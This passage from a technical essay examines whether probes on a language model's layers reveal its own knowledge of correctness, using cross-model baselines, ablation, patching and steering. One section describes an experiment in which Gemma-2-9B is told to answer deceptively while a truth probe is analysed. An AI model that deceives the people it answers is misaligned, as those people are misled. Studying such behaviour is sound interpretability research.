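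A score slightly below 0.5 is unsurprising for the outside probe. Any sign it picks up that the second model will succeed is misleading here, because the second model succeeds only where the first one fails. Some of the gap may be a penalty on the outside probe rather than an advantage of the model's own activations. Ashuach and colleagues reject the explanation that the disagreements are merely harder questions, since difficulty should hurt both probes equally, but that argument does not rule out this penalty, which affects only the outside probe.

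For factual questions, the gap also grew with depth. It was close to zero or slightly negative in the early layers of all three models, became reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15 (a depth of roughly 0.25 to 0.40), and increased towards the last layers. The possible penalty doesn't undermine this pattern much. If it affects outside probes more at late layers, that must be because the second model's late layers contain more information about its own success. Either way, information specific to one model seems to increase with depth, while early layers mainly reflect information that another model could also extract from the question.

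Ashuach and colleagues interpret the factual pattern as the model retrieving facts from memory, though they note that their evidence is correlational. On MATH, the gap stayed around zero at every depth, and on GSM1K it was mostly negative. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the structure of a mathematics problem determines how hard it is for any model. Another possible explanation, as with the weak GSM8K results, is that the probes used activations from before the models began their working, which could run to 2,048 tokens before the answer. The GSM1K result is also less certain, because each pair of the smaller models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems.

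In another test, they replaced each question with a sentence listing only its names and nouns, and trained probes on the model's activations for that sentence. These probes kept about three quarters of the original probes' AUROC margin over chance (0.5) on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and about half on Mintaka. The probes also kept about three quarters on MATH, probably because words such as "eigenvalue" are a clue to how advanced a problem is. On GSM1K the AUROC fell to 0.49, since nouns such as "savings account" are little guide to how hard a calculation is. Much of the signal on factual questions therefore seems to come from how familiar the names are to the model. This isn't a text-only baseline, however, because the model still processes the names, and a name can be familiar to one model but not to another.

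### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Researchers can also compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question and count how often the probe scores the right one higher. This removes every difference between questions, including kinds of difficulty that nobody thought to measure. The probe has to use activations from the generated text, because the prompt's activations are the same for both answers.

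*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested a probe on Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. In a first experiment, it predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written. But a predictor using only the prompt's length and the number of steps in the proof reached 0.686.

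A second experiment, on 1,164 new puzzles, included six facts about each question in the baseline.

| Predictor | AUROC over all questions | Right answer scored higher, same question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 52% |
| Activations | 0.683 | 74% |
| All of them | 0.734 | 69% |

The probe seems to measure more than question difficulty. Over all questions, it predicts as well as the baseline, but with the question fixed, the baseline is close to guessing while the probe scores 74% (73 pairs, 95% interval 64% to 83%).

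The remaining signal may have little to do with hidden knowledge. In 78% of the pairs in the full dataset, the wrong attempt went on to state its answer earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the others, so it may mostly detect whether the model will state its answer early. A classifier that counted the words in the same 48 tokens also ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% on another version of Ouro, and both intervals include chance.

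These probes combined activations from several layers, so they don't compare early layers with late ones. Another experiment in the study made that comparison by training probes to pick the best of several finished answers to the same question. Picking at random would succeed 28% of the time. At layer 8, the probe succeeded 40% of the time on the model's first pass through its layers, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, about the same as at the last layers on the fourth pass. With the question held constant, activations from later in the computation were clearly more useful. However, the probes judged finished answers, some of which were deliberately corrupted versions of correct ones. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 33% to 42%, which the paper could not explain, so the 40% on the first pass may reflect almost no signal.

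### Confidence in the last layers

Difficulty and wording can make early layers look better than they are. Late layers have a shortcut of their own, because the model is about to turn their activations into the next token. It gives each token v in its vocabulary the score

z(v) = u(v) · Norm(h)

where h is the last layer's output and u(v) is a fixed list of weights for that token. The model then converts the scores into probabilities. Since each score is a weighted sum of the normalised activations, a linear probe on the final normalised state can read directly how strongly the model favours a particular first word.

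If refusals count as incorrect answers, a late-layer probe can score well on correctness just by detecting how a refusal begins. The confabulation study took the direction that separates refusals from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B and calculated which tokens it favoured. The top ten were all versions of "as", because nearly all the refusals began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". Llama 3.2 3B refused 63% of the PopQA questions, and leaving out refusals reduced its probe's margin over the best baseline by about a sixth, from 24.9 to 20.8 points.

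A probe may also be reading the model's confidence, which is high when one next token gets most of the probability. Spreading the probability over many tokens lowers confidence and increases the entropy. If a model's confident answers tend to be correct, a late-layer probe may predict correctness by measuring this confidence, which anyone could calculate from the output, rather than the model's judgement of its own answer.

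The first check for confidence is to predict correctness from the token probabilities and entropy alone. In the confabulation study, Qwen3-1.7B gave the tokens of its correct answers a typical probability of 0.90 and those of its other answers 0.86, and the two ranges overlapped heavily. Its five most confident wrong answers averaged about 0.95. Token probabilities were also nearly useless for predicting correctness in the looped-model study, so confidence can't explain much of the probe's success there. Confidence could matter more on multiple-choice questions, where the first token is often the answer.

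A stricter test is to measure what the activations add to everything that a researcher can observe without them. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the prompt, the answer, its length and format, token probabilities and agreement between samples into one baseline, S. They then calculated

gain = AUROC(S and activations) − AUROC(S)

for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one task, the models had to recall catalogue numbers for security weaknesses and attack techniques, and the label recorded whether they had invented any. The gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. There was little room for more, since the numbers themselves already identified Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.98. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the gains were 0.029 and 0.060, but Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when Li and colleagues added the full text of the response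 to the baseline.

They used a single layer, 70% of the way through the model. Repeating the calculation at every layer would show whether a late-layer advantage reflects more than output confidence. Suppose a probe on an early layer scores 0.70 and one on a late layer scores 0.78. If adding the token probabilities to both probes raises the scores to 0.77 and 0.79, the late layer's lead shrinks from 0.08 to 0.02. Most of the original lead then came from information already in the token probabilities.

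The looped-model study at first combined the two kinds of input by using PCA to compress 24,576 activations and a handful of output features together. The output features kept only 0.011% of the weight, so they had almost no effect on the combined probe. Compressing only the activations, then adding the output features, fixed this.

### Whether difficulty counts as self-knowledge

These controls mostly treat difficulty as something to remove, but one could object that recognizing difficulty is a legitimate part of self-knowledge. A student who correctly expects to fail a question about medieval tax law knows something about herself, even if her reason is that almost anyone would fail it.

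*Looking Inward* (2024) defines introspection as a model's ability to access facts about itself that cannot be derived from its training data alone. Information about a question's general difficulty doesn't meet this standard, because a model can learn from its training data that, for example, few people write about medieval tax law. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to facts about their own behaviour, based on a benchmark designed to separate such access from what an outsider could infer. But these tests measure a model's answers when prompted, so they don't show which information a probe uses to predict correctness.

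The strict definition also excludes knowledge about oneself that others can obtain, such as a person's height. If a second model's activations predict the first model's success equally well, the probe has found no evidence of private information, but the first model may still have information about its chances of success. Lugoloobi and colleagues' results for human difficulty scores suggest that some difficulty is also specific to one model. For example, a model may have been trained on a lot of text about one obscure town, which would make questions about that town easier for it than for other models.

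How much this matters depends on what the prediction is for. Difficulty is useful for deciding which questions to send to a human expert, and in the opening example the early-layer probe, with its AUROC of 0.81, would be the one to use. But that probe wouldn't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

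## What a difference between layers would show about reasoning

Suppose a careful study finds that early layers predict a model's correctness better than late ones. It's tempting to conclude that the model settles on its answer early and that the remaining layers only put it into words. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. Early layers predict correctness better than late layers.
2. The difference is not due to the question's difficulty or wording.
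3. The early signal is the model's answer, or an assessment of that answer.
4. The model uses this signal to produce its output.
5. Later layers add nothing that the answer needs.

A depth profile can only support the first premise, and the conclusion could be true even if that premise is false. Suppose an early layer holds the answer, the model uses it, and later layers add nothing. The answer is then settled early, even if correctness is easier to read at layer 30. So if late layers predict correctness better, that wouldn't refute the conclusion.

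### Two models with misleading profiles

Imagine two models with 30 layers each. The first, a solver, works on mathematics problems. Its first 20 layers represent only whether a problem looks hard. Its last 10 layers solve the problem and overwrite the difficulty signal with the digits of the answer. The solver correctly answers 450 of 500 easy-looking problems and 200 of 500 hard-looking ones.

For a probe that gives only two different scores,

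AUROC = 0.5 + (share of correct cases scored high − share of incorrect cases scored high) / 2

In the early layers, the probe gives a high score to 450 of the 650 correct cases and 50 of the 350 incorrect ones, so the AUROC is 0.77. In the last layers, the probe can detect which answer the model is about to give. If every answer is equally likely to be right, the AUROC there is 0.5.

The second model, a retriever, answers factual questions by looking them up in its first five layers, without reasoning. It stores each answer as a vector whose direction identifies the answer and whose length measures how strongly the model associates that answer with the question. If the directions are spread evenly, a linear probe can't measure the length, so the early AUROC is 0.5 even though the early layers contain the information. The last few layers convert the length into a confidence signal along a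 single direction. This signal is high on 600 questions, of which the retriever answers 510 correctly, and low on 400, of which it answers 140 correctly, giving a late AUROC of 0.76.

| | Solver | Retriever |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC in early layers | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| AUROC in late layers | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| What the profile suggests | the answer is settled early | the answer is worked out late |
| Where the answer comes from | the last third of the layers | the first five layers |

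Both profiles are misleading. Most published profiles rise with depth, which makes them closer to the retriever's, so they are not good evidence that models reason in late layers.

### Difficulty, and what ablation adds

Published measurements give little support to the first premise. Among ordinary language models, early layers outperformed later ones most clearly in two models on GSM8K, with AUROCs of about 0.64. The argument could instead use the weaker premise that early layers predict correctness clearly better than chance, but the difficulty objection is strongest for those layers. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own early activations predicted its success no better than another model's did.

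Ablation can help test whether a correctness probe detects more than the wording of questions. In ablation, a researcher switches off part of a model and observes what changes. Zero-ablation replaces the output of an attention or feed-forward part with zeros, so it adds nothing to the residual stream. If the probe only detected wording, there would be no obvious reason to expect its output to change most when the ablated part is one the model needs for answering.

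Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, tested this on eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters and five datasets, mostly of recall questions. Their probe used the last layer's activations at the end of the question to predict how many of 32 sampled answers would be correct. They ablated one attention or feed-forward part at a time and checked whether

accuracy(normal) − accuracy(ablated) ≈ |probe output(ablated) − probe output(normal)|

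This rule explained a median of 33% of the variation in accuracy. In 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, it did significantly better than the same rule with the layers shuffled. Removing one part often has little effect on a large model's performance, so the researchers also ablated random sets of parts and estimated each part's effect by regression. In all but one case, the effects on accuracy and on the probe were again correlated.

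In a second method, causal tracing, Teplica and colleagues blanked out the subject of a question, such as "Google Street View", and then restored the original activations at one layer and token at a time. Restoring an activation usually brought back the model's answer and the probe's confidence to a similar degree. The most important locations were in earlier layers at the subject's name and in later layers at the last token. A depth profile taken only at the last token would miss the locations at the subject's name.

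They conclude that the same parts of the model produce the answer and the confidence. This makes it less likely that their probe detects only wording, but the probe reads the last layer, so damage to any earlier layer can affect both measurements. Zeroing some early or late feed-forward layers can leave a model unable to write coherent text, which lowers accuracy without showing that those layers hold anything specific to the question. Causal tracing can understate the importance of each path when information travels along several at once, because restoring only one may have little effect. The bigger problem for the argument about early layers is that a last-layer probe can't show what an early-layer probe detects.

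### The question, the answer and its correctness

Even if difficulty and wording can't explain an early signal, the signal may not represent an answer. The third premise also conflates holding an answer with holding information about whether it's right, and a layer can do the first without the second.

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) measured the question, the answer and its correctness separately. They gave the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions such as "327+471" and probed its activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. They concentrated on the answer's first digit because the model writes one digit at a time. The 800 problems were balanced between right and wrong answers.

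| What the probe predicts | Early layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Digits of the two numbers being added | 88% to 100% at layer 5 | not reported |
| First digit of the model's answer | low | about 92% |
| First digit of the correct answer | low | over 90% |
| Whether the two first digits match | near chance | over 90% for most methods |

The layer 5 results come from small neural networks. For the answer digits, logistic regression did about as well as these networks, but a probe that treated the digit as a quantity rising along a straight line failed at every layer. The model seems to arrange digits in a circle, so Sun, Stolfo and Sachan also used a probe that projects the activations onto a plane and reads off an angle:

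digit = (10 / 2π) × angle of (w₁ · h, w₂ · h)

This kind of probe worked about as well as the neural network, with far fewer parameters. Two such probes, one trained to read the model's answer and the other to read the correct answer, could then flag an error whenever they disagreed.

In this task, the early layers represent the question, and the result appears only in later layers. Someone who found an accurate probe at layer 5 could easily think the model had already solved the sum, when the probe was only reading the numbers being added. The early layers gave almost no clue to whether the model would answer correctly, even though the numbers were readable there, so the better predictions from later layers probably don't come from how hard each sum looked.

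The late probes might be doing the addition themselves. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan reply that a probe able to add would have succeeded at layer 5, where it could already read both numbers. That argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because with 560 training problems a small network might learn to read digits without learning to add them, and later layers may supply a partial result that makes the rest of the calculation easy. The researchers prefer a similar explanation, in which the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result.

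The same order appeared in written solutions to addition-only GSM8K problems. Error detection stayed near chance until about layer 15, then rose to 80–90%. These findings come mainly from one small model, though a second, Phi-3, gave consistent results.

### Information that the model doesn't use

The arithmetic results also raise doubts about the fourth premise. Half of the model's answers were wrong, but probes found the first digit of the correct answer more than 90% of the time. Even if all the probes' errors were on problems the model got wrong, they would still have found the correct digit for at least 80% of those problems. If the late layers hold this information, the model often fails to use it. When the researchers had the model redo 178 faulty steps that a detector had flagged in its written solutions, it corrected at most 21.

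In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) calls the disconnect between probe and model a main limitation of probing, because researchers train the probe after the model is finished and the model doesn't depend on the probe's output. Belinkov also notes that intervention studies have produced conflicting results. In one study, nudging activations in the direction a probe indicated improved a model's grammar on difficult sentences, which suggests that the probe had found something the model uses.

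The study on the other side is Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, who removed a property from the activations and measured how well the model could still do its job. They trained a linear probe with weights w to predict the property, then subtracted the part of each activation vector that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows how accurately BERT predicted words before and after these changes to its last layer.

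| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Before | After | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92% | 264 | 94% | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 133 | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 94% | 7% | 12% |

Probes could detect where phrases start, but removing this information did not harm BERT's performance. Removing the part of speech did a lot of damage, and the control shows that losing 264 directions doesn't explain it. Removing grammatical relations took out nearly all of BERT's 768 directions, and the control did almost as much damage, so that comparison is not very informative. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance, though six is a small number for estimating a correlation.

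Elazar and colleagues then removed properties at one layer at a time. When BERT predicted a hidden word, part-of-speech information mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, the last layer, but probes could read it accurately only towards the end of the network. When the word was visible, probes could read its part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, yet removing it harmed predictions most at layer 11. A depth profile would not have shown the peak at layer 3 in the first case or any clear peak in the second.

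The method removes only what a linear probe can find. Later layers sometimes recovered the removed property, so if removing it seems to do no harm, the model may still have had the information in another form. Removing a property can also remove others correlated with it.

Newer work on larger models finds similar mismatches between what probes can detect and what changes a model's output. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model, is perfectly accurate at all 32 layers, but interventions work best around layer 5. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear methods could often recover how concepts are related in Qwen3 14B, but that changing the directions these methods found only weakly affected the model's word predictions.

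A probe can also combine features that the model uses with others that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, using a sparse autoencoder to split layer 20's activations into separate features. They told the model to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true or false, removed different sets of features, and counted how often its answer flipped.

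| Features removed | Share of answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Important to both the probe and the model's output | 13% to 27% |
| Important to the probe only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The researchers chose the first set partly because the model's output was sensitive to those features, so its larger effect is unsurprising. The gap was also smaller, at 12% against 8.5%, on statements they had not used to choose the features. Still, the features most closely aligned with the probe were not the ones that most influenced the answer.

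### Patching and steering

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations more directly than probing does. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes to match the first. This would distinguish the two imagined models. If we copied the last token's activations at layer 10 from one question to another, the retriever would give the first question's answer, but the solver would still solve the second question because its last 10 layers would get information about that question from the other tokens.

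In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) used patching to study how Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B answer multiple-choice questions. They also trained linear probes to identify the winning option at several tokens after the list of options. Probes could do this in the middle layers at the line break right after the last option, but only in later layers at the tokens that introduce the answer.

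They then shuffled the letters attached to the options, without retraining the probes. After the last option, the probes still identified the chosen option's position in the list but no longer its letter. Just before the answer, they identified the letter but no longer the position. This suggests that the models first choose an option by its content and later match it to its letter.

To test whether the models use these signals, Wong and colleagues copied only the part of the activations that the probe reads:

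h(patched) = h(second run) + P [h(first run) − h(second run)]

where P keeps the components along the probe's directions and discards the rest. They measured the effect from the score z that the model gives to the first run's answer:

effect = [z(patched) − z(second run)] / [z(first run) − z(second run)]

An effect of 0 means patching changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the score. Right after the last option, where the probe could already identify the winner, the effect was close to 0. It rose sharply only at the final token before the answer. Treating the probe's result as the moment of decision would place the decision at the end of the options, where patching hardly affects the answer.

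A failed patch is weaker evidence than a successful one, so the early signal could still matter. The patch changed only a few directions at one token, and the model may store its choice in other directions or at several tokens at once. A later layer could also overwrite the patch. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* suggests that this happens to a vision model's summary token, which gathers information from the whole image. Probes could read the number of objects from this token by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers, perhaps because attention was still adding information in between.

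Steering doesn't need a second input. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model is writing:

h → h + αw

where α sets the strength. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, applied this to directions that predict a model's answer before it writes any reasoning. They gave five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. Difference-of-means probes at the last prompt token predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.99 for questions about anachronisms, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped the models most. The probes predicted which answer a model would give, not whether it was correct.

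They steered at the layer where the probe did best, pushing each model away from answers it had got right. This flipped more answers than adding random vectors of the same size perpendicular to w. In one example, Gemma or Qwen-style reasoning changed along with the answer. The steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to justify a wrong conclusion.

These results fit the idea that the models had chosen an answer in advance, but Cox and colleagues point out that steering may have directly changed the choice of answer word, because they steered at every token after the prompt, including those where the model states its answer. Stopping the steering just before the answer would test this. Strong steering also damages the text in general, and even steering in random directions flipped up to about half the answers, as guessing would. The researchers argue that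 carefully invented false premises are a sign of intact reasoning. However, a language model judged that 108 of 200 randomly sampled flipped answers contained false premises and also reached a conclusion that didn't follow from them, which looks more like general damage.

Steering had a negligible effect in the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, even for anachronisms, where the probe's AUROC was above 0.9. A probe can therefore predict an answer that steering can't easily change.

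The best evidence for the fourth premise comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which reports that steering a model's internal confidence changes how often it declines to answer, and attributes 67% of the total effect to the change in confidence. Models therefore seem to use some assessment of their chances of being correct when deciding whether to answer. But the argument for an early answer requires that they also use it to work out the answer, which this result doesn't show.

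### What later layers still contribute

The fifth premise fails in the addition experiments, where the result became readable only in the later layers. Strictly speaking, it also fails for multiple-choice questions, because a model that has chosen the right option still has to match that option to its letter, and a mistake in that step would make the answer wrong.

A defender could reply that finding a letter isn't reasoning, and that later layers add nothing to the content of the answer. This narrower premise is more plausible for recall questions and would be true of the imagined retriever. To test it, one would have to ablate the later layers and check whether the content of the answer is still present, for example by training a separate classifier to decode it from the last remaining layer. Ablating one layer at a time isn't enough, because other layers may compensate. Csordás and colleagues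 found that skipping a layer in the second half of a model had little effect on later tokens, but such a layer could still be essential for the token the model is about to write.

An answer that is present early may also change later. Cox and colleagues took correct responses and replaced the written reasoning with either an ellipsis or similar reasoning that contained a mistake. On questions about anachronisms, the ellipsis changed only 2% to 14% of the answers, so the models could usually reach their answer without written reasoning. The mistaken reasoning changed 52% to 78%, so the models had not fully committed to that answer.

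### Tests that separate the explanations

Early or late layers might predict correctness better for several reasons, which further experiments could tell apart. The tests below assume that the advantage has already held up on new questions, with the probe's regularization penalty tuned separately for each layer.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Test that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
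| **Early lead:** early layers register difficulty or wording | Another model's activations predict success equally well | Cross-model baseline at each layer, and separate AUROCs for questions of similar difficulty |
| **Early lead:** the model settles its answer early | A probe can name the answer early, and the answer survives without the later layers | Patch early activations between questions of equal difficulty and check whether the answer follows; then ablate the later layers together |
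| **Early lead:** later layers make the same signal harder to read | A nonlinear probe loses less accuracy in late layers than a linear one | Compare both probes at every layer, then remove the directions that most affect the next token and retrain the linear probe |
| **Late lead:** the model works out its answer late | Probes for the answer fail early, even nonlinear ones, and early patches at the last token don't carry the answer over | Probe for the answer itself at every layer and token, then patch the layers where it first appears |
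| **Late lead:** the last layers expose confidence in the next token | Token probabilities predict correctness about as well as the late probe | Add the token probabilities to the early and late probes and see whether the lead disappears |
| **Late lead:** later layers make an early signal easier to read | A nonlinear probe already does well in early layers | Compare linear and nonlinear probes, with a control task to check that the nonlinear one isn't memorising |
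| **Late lead:** the model assesses its answer and acts on the result | Changing the signal changes how often the model declines to answer or revises its answer | Steer along the probe's direction, with random directions of the same size as a control, and stop before the answer tokens |
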